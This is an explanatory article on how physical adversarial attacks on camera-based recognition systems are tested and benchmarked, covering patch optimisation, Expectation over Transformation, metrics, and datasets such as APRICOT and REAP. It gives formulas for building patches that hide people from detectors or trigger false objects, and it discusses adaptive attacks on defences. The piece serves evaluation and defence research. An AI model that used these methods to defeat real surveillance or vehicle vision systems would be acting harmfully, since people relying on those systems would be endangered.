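# Shared benchmarks and test protocols for physical adversarial attacks

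## What a physical adversarial test measures and why published results do not compare

A physical adversarial attack changes an object or scene before a camera records it, to make a recognition system err. The change might be a sticker on a stop sign, a printed shirt or a new paint scheme for a car. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) separates these attacks from digital ones by what the attacker can reach. A physical attacker controls only what is in front of the camera, while a digital attacker can edit the pixels before they enter the model.

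The most common form of physical adversarial attack is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers a limited area of an object or scene and is computed to cause an error. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with a sticker aimed at image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Much of the later work concerns object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name each one. A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, because it can miss an object, misname it, or draw a box around nothing.

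### One patch, from pattern to output

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body to disappear from the output of YOLOv2, a widely used detector. YOLOv2 divides the image into a coarse grid and makes five guesses per grid cell. Each guess consists of a box, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains any object at all) and a score for every class of object. To build the patch, Thys and colleagues started from random pixels, pasted them onto photographs of pedestrians, ran the detector, and adjusted the patch again and again to lower this sum:

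$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. $L_{nps}$ sums the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. $L_{tv}$ increases as neighbouring pixels differ more, so minimising it keeps the pattern smooth enough for a camera to pick up. The weights α and β were set by trial and error.

With the patch pasted into test photographs, the detector found 26.46% of the people it had found without the patch. A square of random noise in the same place lowered the figure to 87.14%, so some of the effect comes from covering part of a person. For the physical test, the three researchers filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. They judged that it worked quite well in general but gave no number.

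The result of a physical test depends on many steps between the digital file and the model's output. The printer shifts the colours by an amount that can vary. Placement matters too, and Thys and colleagues saw most of their failures when the patch sat away from the middle of the person. Pose, clothing and background also vary, and light changes the patch's brightness and casts shadows across it. Distance and viewing angle determine how many pixels the patch fills. As it shrinks, neighbouring colours blend and fine detail is lost, an effect that Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) set out to counter in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. The camera adds noise and blur, and software usually resizes the frame before the model receives it, which blends the colours again. The result also depends on the choice of model and the score above which the system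 reports a person.

### Optimising over many simulated views

A pattern computed for one exact image often fails after a small change of angle or light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this through Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. Let $x$ be the original image or surface texture, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the wrong label the attacker wants. Let $t$ be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a complete 3D rendering, drawn from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. The attacker then looks for

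$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

The first expression is the average log-probability of the wrong label over all the simulated views. The second limits the visible difference, measured by $d$, to at most $\epsilon$ so that people can still recognise the object. In practice, the program draws a new batch of transformations at each step and adjusts the pattern to raise the average log-probability over that batch. Brown and colleagues used the same idea for their patch, but they removed the limit and also averaged over background images and positions.

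For objects they meant to 3D-print, Athalye and colleagues varied the simulated brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2.0. They also varied each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 to allow for printing errors. They then photographed a printed turtle from 100 viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs.

Athalye and colleagues point out that EoT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Every EoT attack depends on its builder's guesses about distance, angle and light, so a test at three metres may favour a patch optimised for close range over one that would work better at ten.

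### Counting errors

For a detector, a true positive (TP) is a box that matches a real object, a false negative (FN) is a real object without a matching box, and a false positive (FP) is a box that matches nothing. Whether a box "matches" depends on its intersection over union with the true box, that is, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Many papers require at least 0.5. From these counts follow

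$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Lowering a detector's score threshold lets it find more objects but usually also produces more false boxes. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number, the mean precision over a range of recall levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes.

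AP can be a misleading measure of attacks meant to hide objects. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, placed digital patches in a corner of the image, away from any person, and measured AP for people. One patch cut AP from 76.13% to 10.56%. When they ignored false boxes on the patch itself, AP returned to 74.36%, because the detector still found nearly everybody. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, prefer recall for such attacks because it counts missed objects directly.

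Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack causes the intended error, but papers calculate it differently. Guesmi and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the total number of adversarial examples. Lian and colleagues use $1 - M_{attack}/M_{clean}$, where $M$ is a detection measure such as recall, with and without the attack. If a detector finds 80 of 100 people without patches and 40 with them, the second formula gives 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 50%. A tester who counts every missed person as a success reports 60%, even though the detector had missed 20 of them without patches.

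The choice of "intended error" can matter just as much. Of the 100 turtle photographs, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong class, and 2 correctly. The success rate is 82% if only "rifle" counts and 98% if any wrong label counts. For a printed baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, the two figures are 59% and 90%.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, as Thys and colleagues had to YOLOv2. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on one model and then uses it against another. Guesmi and colleagues call this "grey-box", but others count it as black-box, so an attack labelled "black-box" may or may not be a transfer attack.

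A patch can be much less effective on a detector it was not made for. When Bagley and colleagues digitally tested the patch of Thys and colleagues, AP fell from 100% to 24.97% on YOLOv2, the model it was made for, but only to 72.55% on Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. They also tested transfer with physical patches but found the results too poor to report. An attack can fail even on a network with the same architecture if the weights differ. The strongest hiding patch that Labarbarie and colleagues tested lowered AP by about 17 percentage points on the YOLOv2 network it was made for, but by less than one point on a YOLOv2 network with other weights. Moving the patch to the opposite corner of the image reduced the 17-point drop to about six points.

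An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, which makes it a much harder test than an attack designed without that knowledge. For example, some defences randomly transform each incoming image to break up adversarial patterns. An attacker who knows this can include the same transformations in $T$, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that such defences are not secure.

### The print-and-photograph test of 2016

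In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when photographed. They had full access to the classifier, Inception v3, and altered whole images very slightly instead of adding a patch. Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, had submitted their paper earlier but published it later.

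They used three methods. The "fast" method shifts every pixel once, by an amount ε, in the direction that raises the classifier's error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps of the same kind, and the "least-likely class" method steps towards the label that the classifier considers least probable. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255 they tried ε at 2, 4, 8 and 16. The test itself ran as follows:

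1. They arranged pairs of clean and adversarial images on a page, put QR codes in the corners, and printed the page on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch.
2. They photographed it by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead.
3. A program read the QR codes, which identified the batch of images, used their positions to straighten the photograph, and cropped each image to its original size. If the program missed any corner, they threw out the whole photograph. This cost them typically 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%.
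4. The classifier labelled the digital originals and the cropped photographs.

Beyond that, they deliberately did not control light, angle or distance, so that ordinary variation could ruin the attack. They tested each combination of method and ε on 102 randomly chosen images, and did a second run on 102 images on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence.

To express what printing and photographing did to the attack, they defined a destruction rate:

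$$d = \frac{\text{images with clean version right, adversarial version wrong, photographed adversarial version right}}{\text{images with clean version right, adversarial version wrong}}$$

The destruction rate measures how well an attack survives printing and photographing, so an attack with a worse rate can still fool the classifier on more images. In an invented example, the classifier correctly labels 16 of 20 clean images, and the adversarial versions of 10 of those 16 fool it on screen. After printing and photographing, it labels 4 of the 10 correctly again, so the destruction rate is 4/10, or 40%, and 6 images still fool it. A second attack fools it on all 16 on screen, but it labels 8 of them correctly again after printing and photographing. That destruction rate is 50%, and 8 images still fool the classifier.

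An attack's ranking on screen is a poor guide to its ranking in physical tests. In the random-image runs at ε = 16, the destruction rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the least-likely class method. The classifier labelled 36.3% of the fast method's images correctly on screen and 36.4% in photographs, while for the least-likely class method the figure rose from 1.0% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that iterative methods such as this one depend on subtler changes, which are lost when the image is photographed. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) also found, using printed and scanned ballots, that the most effective attacks on screen were not the most effective on paper.

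The destruction rate counts an adversarial image as surviving if the classifier still gets its photograph wrong, even if a poor photograph caused the error. Photographing also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 85.3% to 79.8% on one set. With 102 images, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way for a rate near 50%.

### Why later results do not compare

The 2016 test used the same printer, phone and classifier for every attack. Later papers each used their own setup. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested traffic signs printed on A4 paper, far smaller than real signs. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) used two actors in printed shirts and trousers, and reported AP for the digital test but ASR for the physical one.

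| Test | Physical object | Target | Views | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Whole images on office paper | Image classifier | Phone held roughly straight on | Accuracy, destruction rate |
| Athalye and colleagues | Two 3D-printed objects | Image classifier | 100 photographs per object, from many sides | Share labelled as the chosen class |
| Thys and colleagues | 40 cm patch | Person detector | Video | No figure |
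| *The Outline of Deception* | Signs on A4 paper | Traffic-sign classifier | Several distances and angles, including 0.5 m | ASR |
| *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* | Shirts and trousers | Person detectors | Images of two actors | ASR |

Nobody can rank these attacks from the published figures. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to differences in angle, light, distance and sometimes printer, and to samples too small for statistical conclusions. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies still report results for only a few viewpoints or distances, so how the attacks perform in between is unknown. Bagley and colleagues object in particular to success rates over video frames, because these depend on how long the person on film stands where the patch works.

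Testing all the attacks in one afternoon would help, but outdoors, conditions can still change between tests. Lian and colleagues show comparison photographs in which the viewing angle and shadows differ from one attack to the next, and either can change a model's output by itself. The field lacks comparability, the degree to which a difference between two results reflects the attacks or models rather than the test conditions. The direct way to get it is to use aligned conditions, meaning the same viewpoints, light, scenes and camera settings for every attack. But fixing these conditions may reduce realism, the degree to which a test's conditions and results match those of actual use.

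Researchers have proposed four kinds of shared test. A public set of photographs of printed patches, such as APRICOT by Braunegg and colleagues, lets everyone run their models on the same pictures. A rendered benchmark, such as REAP by Hingun and colleagues, inserts a digital patch into real photographs and adjusts it to match the perspective and lighting of each scene. A simulator benchmark, such as PADetBench by Lian and colleagues, generates the scene, the object, the patch and the camera by computer, and can repeat the same view for each attack. A test protocol is a written procedure that fixes the materials, conditions, measurements and reporting, and leaves the physical work to each laboratory.

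## Testing against a fixed set of photographs of printed patches

A public set of photographs of printed patches lets anyone test a model or a defence without a printer or a camera. In *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released what they believed was the first such set for object detectors. Most earlier tests had been digital or close to laboratory conditions, and the team wanted photographs that varied widely in position, distance, light and viewing angle.

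The set works well for testing defences that find or remove patches. It is less useful for measuring how much effectiveness an attack loses when the patch is printed, because patch size distorts the main comparison.

### From 60 patches to 1,011 photographs

Unlike Thys and colleagues' patch, APRICOT's patches make a detector report an object that isn't there. On a road, such a patch could make a self-driving car brake or swerve for a car that does not exist.

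The patches target three detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then names them, while SSD and RetinaNet do both in a single pass. All three came ready-trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Braunegg and colleagues built the set as follows:

1. They chose ten COCO classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. For each class and each detector they computed one round and one square patch, which makes 60. They used Expectation over Transformation with random COCO photographs as backgrounds, every rotation in the plane of the image, and scales from 5% to 50% of the image. They did not simulate shear, a slanting distortion of the kind that appears when a camera sees a flat print from the side.
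2. They printed each patch 10 inches (about 25 cm) across on a 12-inch sheet of matte card, using one Canon photo printer.
3. In summer 2019 they gave each of 20 volunteers three patches at random. The volunteers photographed them with their phones in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distances and angles they liked.
4. Annotators marked the patch in every photograph with a box. Three of them also judged the viewing angle by eye: nearly head-on (under 5°), angled (5° to 45°) or severely angled (over 45°).
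5. The team set aside six patches (138 photographs) for development and 54 patches (873 photographs) for the final test. No photographer contributed to both parts.

Each patch appears in 10 to 42 photographs, with a median of 15, and typically fills about 2% of the picture. The card is visibly bent in about a quarter of the photographs. Only about 15 photographs (1.5%) show the patch at a steep angle. The annotators all agreed on the angle in only about 70% of cases, and the annotations do not cover distance or light.

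Twenty volunteers each photographed three patches, which works out to one volunteer per patch. Comparing two APRICOT patches therefore also means comparing two sets of places, and often two people's habits with a camera. Detectors and defences all receive identical pictures, so the set allows them to be compared under the same conditions, but it does not allow this for attacks.

### The scoring rule

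Braunegg and colleagues count a "fooling event" when a detector draws a box on or around the patch that meets all of these conditions:

- its confidence is above 0.30, the standard threshold in the software library that supplied the detectors;
- its intersection over union with the patch's box is at least 0.10;
- it is no more than twice as large as the patch's box.

The event is "targeted" if the detector also labels the box with the class the patch was designed to produce. The attack success rate is the share of patches that cause at least one such event. Every photograph contains exactly one patch, so this is also the share of photographs with such an event.

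The overlap requirement is low because a patch often triggers several small boxes instead of one that fits it. Raising the minimum to 0.50 lowers the rates only slightly. The size limit excludes detections of real objects behind the patch. Suppose a patch's box measures 200 by 200 pixels. A false "apple" box of 70 by 70 pixels inside it has an overlap of 4,900/40,000, or 0.12, and counts. If the patch lies on a bench and the detector draws a correct box of 600 by 300 pixels around the bench, the overlap of 0.22 is high enough, but the size limit excludes the box because it is 4.5 times as large as the patch's.

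Targeted success is fairly easy to interpret, although some patches contain areas that look like their target, such as apple-like shapes in a patch for "apple". Results are harder to interpret when any label counts as success. In the photographs, square patches often produced "TV", "handbag", "book" or "kite", while round ones produced "kite", "umbrella" and sometimes "frisbee" or "doughnut". A detector might well make some of these errors with any brightly coloured card of the same shape. Photographs of ordinary printed cards in the same places would show how many of the errors occur without an adversarial patch, but every APRICOT photograph contains one. Thys and colleagues included a control of this kind, a square of random noise.

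### How patch size distorts the comparison with digital results

For the digital comparison, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each patch into 15 COCO photographs at random rotations and at sizes from 5% to 25% of the image. They ran the detectors on these composites and on the photographs of printed patches. In the white-box case, targeted success was 50% on the composites and 17% on the photographs of printed patches for Faster R-CNN, 23% and 6% for SSD, and 39% and 3% for RetinaNet. They conclude that patches become less effective when photographed and treat the digital figures as an upper limit on physical performance.

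However, the two tests used very different patch sizes. The paper classifies a patch as small if it covers less than 10% of the image, medium from 10% to 20%, and large above that. For Faster R-CNN, the digital targeted success rate is 7% with small patches, 64% with medium ones and 83% with large ones. Two thirds of the digital images for this detector contain medium or large patches, but of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, 333 show small ones, 9 medium and 2 large.

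For small patches alone, targeted attacks on Faster R-CNN succeed more often in photographs (15%) than digitally (7%), which reverses the gap. Success with any label is still lower in photographs, at 41% compared with 80% digitally.

The same breakdown allows a fairer comparison for all three detectors. The digital rate for each size can be weighted by the share of photographs that show patches of that size. For Faster R-CNN this gives

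$$0.07 \cdot \frac{333}{344} + 0.64 \cdot \frac{9}{344} + 0.83 \cdot \frac{2}{344} \approx 0.09$$

Applied to every white-box case, the calculation gives these figures:

| Detector | Success counted | Digital, as published | Digital, with the photographs' mix of sizes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Targeted | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD | Targeted | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | Targeted | 39% | 8% | 3% |
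| Faster R-CNN | Any label | 89% | 80% | 43% |
| SSD | Any label | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | Any label | 78% | 62% | 29% |

With sizes matched, targeted success is higher in photographs for one detector, equal for another and lower for the third. The drop from 50% to 17% is therefore not evidence that printing and photographing cut targeted success by two thirds. Errors with any label, however, are still much less frequent in photographs for all three detectors.

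Even the matched figures are rough. The small digital patches cover 5% to 10% of the image, while the typical photographed patch covers about 2%, so size may still explain part of the remaining loss. If the 5% to 50% range used to compute the patches also refers to area, most of the photographed patches are smaller than any size they were computed for. The higher physical rate on Faster R-CNN could be partly chance. There were about 50 hits in 333 photographs, compared with 7 in 100 digital images, but the photographs show only 20 different patches, and a few of these might account for most of the hits.

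The results on viewing angle also rest on few photographs. Braunegg and colleagues report that severely angled patches cause errors, whatever the label, far more often than other patches. On Faster R-CNN, severely angled patches made for that detector caused errors in 7 of 9 photographs, but those made for RetinaNet did so in only 1 of 5.

The transfer results also give mixed support to digital testing. Patches made for Faster R-CNN had 37% targeted success on RetinaNet digitally but only 5% in photographs. Patches made for SSD had 8% targeted success on Faster R-CNN digitally and 14% in photographs, where they worked better on Faster R-CNN than on SSD itself. Across all nine pairings of patch and detector, digital and physical rates correlate at about 0.5 for targeted success and just under 0.8 for any label. Braunegg and colleagues infer that an attacker can develop a patch digitally and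 have "some confidence" in how it will do in the real world. That seems fair for success with any label, but less so for targeted success.

### What a patch detector learns

APRICOT has no training photographs, because collecting enough of them would have cost too much. To train a model that finds patches, Braunegg and colleagues pasted synthetic patches onto COCO photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. They started from a Faster R-CNN model that none of the APRICOT patches targeted.

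They made one training set with strong adversarial patches, one with adversarial patches of varying strength, and a control with patches of Gaussian noise, which are just random pixel values. With each set they trained one model to find patches alone and another to find both patches and ordinary COCO objects. Average precision on the APRICOT test photographs, at a minimum overlap of 0.50, was:

| Patches used in training | Model finds patches and objects | Model finds patches only |
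|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial | 94.3% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial, varying strength | 93.7% | 61.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.6% | 47.8% |

The best model scores 94.3% on APRICOT, and a model trained without adversarial patterns scores 93.6%. Braunegg and colleagues take this to mean that shape, colour and strong texture are enough to find the patches. Most of the models' most confident false alarms were colourful, highly textured objects, which is consistent with this interpretation. A high score may therefore show only that a model can spot bright, busy squares and discs.

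Without ordinary objects to learn from, the noise-trained model falls well behind in the right-hand column, which shows that the adversarial pattern carries some extra information. The noise-trained model also trails slightly in the left-hand column, 63.5% to 68.6%, under a stricter score that averages over overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95. But the result a user is most likely to quote does not depend on that extra information. This is a good reason to include a noise control in benchmarks for patch defences, such as the later APDE.

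Braunegg and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade a detector that relies on bright colours by using a patch with colours and textures closer to those of a natural scene, or by designing the patch with full access to the detector.

They also tried defences that need no example of a patch. One runs the detector's final layers several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predicted class varies. Another checks whether the detector's internal representation of an object is unusual for its class. Both helped separate the 273 boxes that patches had caused from the other detections, 4,428 boxes in all. Neither can detect a patch that doesn't cause a false box. A third method compresses and reconstructs small squares of the image and flags those it reconstructs badly. This also worked, but it flagged foliage too.

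False alarms matter more when patches are rare. Braunegg and colleagues suggest mixing APRICOT with ordinary COCO photographs so that about 2.5% of the images contain a patch. A hypothetical defence might flag 98% of images with a patch and 5% of those without. Among 1,000 images, 25 of them with a patch, it would raise about 25 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A test on the patch photographs alone would miss these false alarms because it would include no clean images.

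### Masks, T-shirts and digital-physical pairs

A box around a patch is too coarse for developing a defence that erases patches, especially if the patch is round or at an angle. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) therefore added APRICOT-Mask, which marks the exact pixels of the patch in every APRICOT photograph. Three annotators drew the masks, and the team reviewed them and used them to make more accurate boxes.

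Their own defence uses one network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, expands the marked area to a complete patch shape, and blacks it out before the detector receives the image. On APRICOT, it lowered the targeted success rate against a Faster R-CNN model from 7.97% to 2.17% under the same scoring rule. The test used the 138 development photographs, so these percentages correspond to 11 photographs without the defence and 3 with it. The 138 photographs show only six different patches and, because each volunteer had three patches, probably came from two people.

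APRICOT has no training photographs, so Liu and colleagues trained and tuned their network on the 873 test photographs and tested it on the development photographs. The two sets share no patches or photographers, so this swap legitimately tests whether the network can find unfamiliar APRICOT patches. But all 60 patches come from one attack method, one printer and one kind of card. The results also can't be compared directly with results from tests on the 873 photographs.

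Blacking out parts of an image can also hide real objects. The 2019 version of APRICOT had no annotations for ordinary objects, so nobody could measure this effect directly on its photographs. MITRE now provides separate annotation files for patches, ordinary COCO objects, and both together. It recommends the object file for measuring detection of ordinary objects before and after adding a defence.

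APRICOT contains only patches that create false objects. For patches that hide people, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, released AdvT-shirt-1K, which contains 1,131 photographs of nine printed T-shirt designs. They took the photographs with the help of 20 participants in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The photographs show from one to more than ten people, with boxes around the people and the patches. An image generator made each design by altering an ordinary picture to fool a detector while keeping the picture recognisable. These designs therefore complement APRICOT's bright squares and discs for testing whether a patch detector relies on garish colours.

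Wang and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv5s on the photographs and concluded that the shirts evade it effectively. To attribute this to the adversarial pattern, one would need to know how often the detector misses the same people in ordinary printed shirts, because a picture with no adversarial changes can also mislead it. In a digital test in the same paper, the unaltered starting picture had an attack success rate of 35.0% on YOLOv5s, compared with 69.9% for the patch made for that detector and 15.5% for a plain grey patch. Success meant that the patch misled the detector at confidence and overlap thresholds of 0.5. The team refined its method several times during the six months it spent collecting and annotating the photographs, so the nine designs may not all represent the same version of the attack.

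A different kind of set pairs each digital image with a photograph of its printout. Jan, Messou and colleagues made 200 such pairs for *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, a 2019 study of attacks on image classifiers, and released their data and tools. Like Kurakin and colleagues before them, they altered whole images instead of using patches. They used the pairs to train a network that predicts how an image will look after it is printed and photographed. The attack then starts from this predicted photograph instead of the clean digital image.

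To test it, they altered 102 other images so that the classifier would give each one the label it considered least likely. They fixed the printouts to a turntable and took more than 3,000 photographs over all their experiments. On screen, every method produced the intended label every time. In photographs taken from straight ahead, the success rate was 0% for the basic iterative method, 78% for Expectation over Transformation and 91% for the new method. At 45°, the rates for the last two fell to 33% and 62%.

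Jan and colleagues also changed one piece of equipment at a time, which few physical tests do. Expectation over Transformation succeeded 78% of the time with the original equipment, 91% with another printer, and 68% with another phone. Changing the printer made as much difference as switching to the new method. Some of that difference may be chance, since the test used 102 images, but it is a good reason not to compare success rates from laboratories with different printers. Changing the classifier had a larger effect, with the new method's success falling from 91% to between 35% and 54% on three other models.

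Digital-physical pairs are most useful for checking a simulation of printing and photographing against real photographs. In this case, the predicted images became more similar to the real ones as the number of training pairs rose from 50 to 200, but adding more pairs hardly helped. The attack's success rate is a poor measure of the simulation's accuracy, however. When Jan and colleagues started from real photographs instead of predicted ones, success fell from 91% to 84%. The 200 pairs come from one printer and one phone, so a simulation that matches them may not match other equipment.

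### Where a fixed set misleads

If two defences receive the same APRICOT photographs and one finds more patches, the difference cannot come from light, angle or printing. This makes the set good for comparing methods that find patches, remove them, or flag the false boxes they cause. It can also reveal a weak defence with little effort, since a defence that fails against patches from 2019 is unlikely to stop an attacker who has studied how it works.

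A fixed set of photographs cannot provide a physical test of a new attack, because the new patch must be printed and photographed. A researcher can paste a new digital patch over an old one in an APRICOT photograph, but the new pixels have never passed through a printer or a camera, so this is a digital or rendered test on an APRICOT background. A claim that a new patch "works on APRICOT" is a physical result only if the paper describes printing and photographing that patch.

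A fixed set of photographs also cannot be used to test adaptive attacks, because nobody can redesign the patches to counter a defence invented after the photographs were taken. In digital experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adapting to a defence can make an attack much more effective. On COCO photographs with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, an undefended Faster R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 14.4%. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, raised this to 37.2% when the attacker ignored the compression, but only to 18.0% when the attacker took it into account. The corresponding figures for smoothing the image were 38.1% and 17.5%. With their own defence, precision fell only from 45.0% to 44.0% in the same digital experiments. Their APRICOT test could only measure the case in which the attacker knows nothing of the defence.

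A paper that calls a defence robust on the basis of APRICOT alone has tested it only against attackers who did not know about the defence. Supporting the claim also requires testing against an attacker with access to both the detector and the defence, at least digitally and preferably with newly printed patches.

Low success rates on a new detector are just as easy to misread. In the photographs, patches made for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had 0% targeted success on SSD, while patches made for SSD reached 6%. Someone who tested SSD with only the other detectors' patches might have concluded that it was immune. The same mistake is possible with a detector released after 2019, since none of the 60 patches were made for it. A low score shows that these patches transfer badly to the new detector, and a patch made for it might succeed far more often.

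The first number to check is the attack success rate without any defence. If it is already near zero, even a useless defence will appear to work, because there is almost nothing to prevent. The rate should come with counts, because each hit on the 138 development photographs changes it by 0.7 percentage points. It also helps to know which patches caused the hits, since several photographs of one strong patch are not independent evidence.

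Splitting the photographs at random can also put pictures of the same patch in both the training and test data, so a model can succeed by memorizing that patch. The original split prevents this by using different patches and photographers for training and testing, but it leaves other shortcuts. For example, the printed area is 10 inches wide on a 12-inch card, so a model could learn to detect the border. To check whether a model is just detecting printed cards, a user can photograph noise prints and ordinary posters on the same card and see if the model flags them as often as the adversarial patches.

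## Rendering patches into real photographs

A rendered benchmark lets a researcher test any new patch on thousands of real scenes without printing it. But the result depends on how well the software simulates printing and photographing the patch.

REAP, which Hingun and colleagues presented in 2023 at the computer-vision conference ICCV, renders patches onto 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world. The main version sorts the signs into 100 specific kinds. A simpler version, REAP-S, sorts them into 11 classes by shape and size, such as octagon or large rectangle. An earlier edition of the paper called this simpler version REAP, so figures quoted from that edition apply to REAP-S.

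### From a sign's outline to a rendered patch

Mapillary Vistas marks the exact pixels of every traffic sign but puts all signs in one class. Hingun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a related collection with detailed sign labels and used it to sort the signs. A program then finds the position of each sign in four steps:

1. It traces the sign's outline and takes the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses it. This repairs outlines where, for example, a branch covers part of the edge.
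2. It fits an ellipse to the hull. If the ellipse fits badly, the sign is not round, and the program fits a polygon.
3. It compares this shape with the classifier's label and flags any disagreement for a person to check.
4. It picks four keypoints, which are either four fixed corners of the polygon or the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes.

The team also looked through all the annotations and corrected errors by hand.

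The four keypoints determine a perspective transform. A point $(u, v)$ on a sign seen from the front appears in the photograph at

$$x = \frac{h_1u + h_2v + h_3}{h_7u + h_8v + 1}, \qquad y = \frac{h_4u + h_5v + h_6}{h_7u + h_8v + 1}$$

A perspective transform has eight unknowns, and each keypoint supplies two equations, so four keypoints are enough to solve for it. The transform then places every point of the patch. Triangular signs have only three corners, which are enough only for an affine transform with six unknowns. An affine transform can turn and slant the patch, but it can't make the far edge shorter than the near one.

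The software also needs the real size of the sign to work out how much of it a 10-inch patch covers. A photograph doesn't show the size, so Hingun and colleagues assumed one size per class, taken from US guidelines for expressways. They treated every stop sign as 36 inches wide, although real ones may also measure 24 or 48 inches.

The relighting step uses two numbers per sign:

$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

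Here $P$ is a pixel value in the digital patch, from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The software pools the red, green and blue values of all the pixels on the sign. It sets β to the 20th percentile of these values and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. In effect, β controls the brightness and α the contrast.

Take an invented stop sign in the shade, with a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55. This gives β = 0.15 and α = 0.40. A patch pixel with a red value of 0.90 and a green value of 0.10 changes as follows:

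$$0.40 \cdot 0.90 + 0.15 = 0.51, \qquad 0.40 \cdot 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.19$$

The difference between the two values shrinks from 0.80 to 0.32, so the patch looks darker and duller, as a real print in the shade would.

The formula treats all three colour channels alike, so it cannot reproduce the tint of evening sun or a street lamp. It also applies the same two numbers to the whole patch, so it cannot reproduce a shadow across half of it. On a mostly white sign, even the 20th percentile may be bright. If the two percentiles were 0.60 and 0.75, the software would turn black ink into light grey, and the patch would lose contrast that a real print would keep.

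Finally, the software combines the patch with the photograph. It starts with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and applies the perspective transform to both the mask and the relit patch. Let $K$ be the transformed mask, $Q$ the transformed patch and $X$ the photograph. The new image is

$$X_{new} = X + K \odot (Q - X)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $K$ is 1, the patch replaces the photograph, and where $K$ is 0, the photograph stays as it was. At the edge of the patch, the transformed mask takes values between 0 and 1, which blends the patch into the sign. Nothing in the equation stands for the printer's colour errors, lens blur or sensor noise.

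Every step is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a tiny change in one patch pixel would alter the final image. In the example above, raising a patch value by 0.01 raises the relit value by 0.004. The program can trace this change through the detector and calculate whether a lighter or darker pixel would cause more errors. An attacker can therefore optimise a patch on real scenes instead of the random backgrounds and rotations of a simple Expectation over Transformation. Without differentiable steps, the attacker would have to search by trial and error. The same calculation makes adversarial training practical. This defence trains the detector on images containing patches computed to fool it.

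To run REAP, a user supplies a patch, a mask for its position on the sign, and a detector. The published code takes each sign's keypoints and relighting values from a table and applies them to the patch. A full evaluation takes about five hours or less on one Nvidia V100 graphics card and six processor cores.

### What the realism check measured

To choose their transforms, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one per REAP-S class, in four scenes with different lighting. They took each photograph with and without a printed adversarial patch, which made 44 pairs. They then rendered the patch onto each photograph of a bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the same sign with the printed patch.

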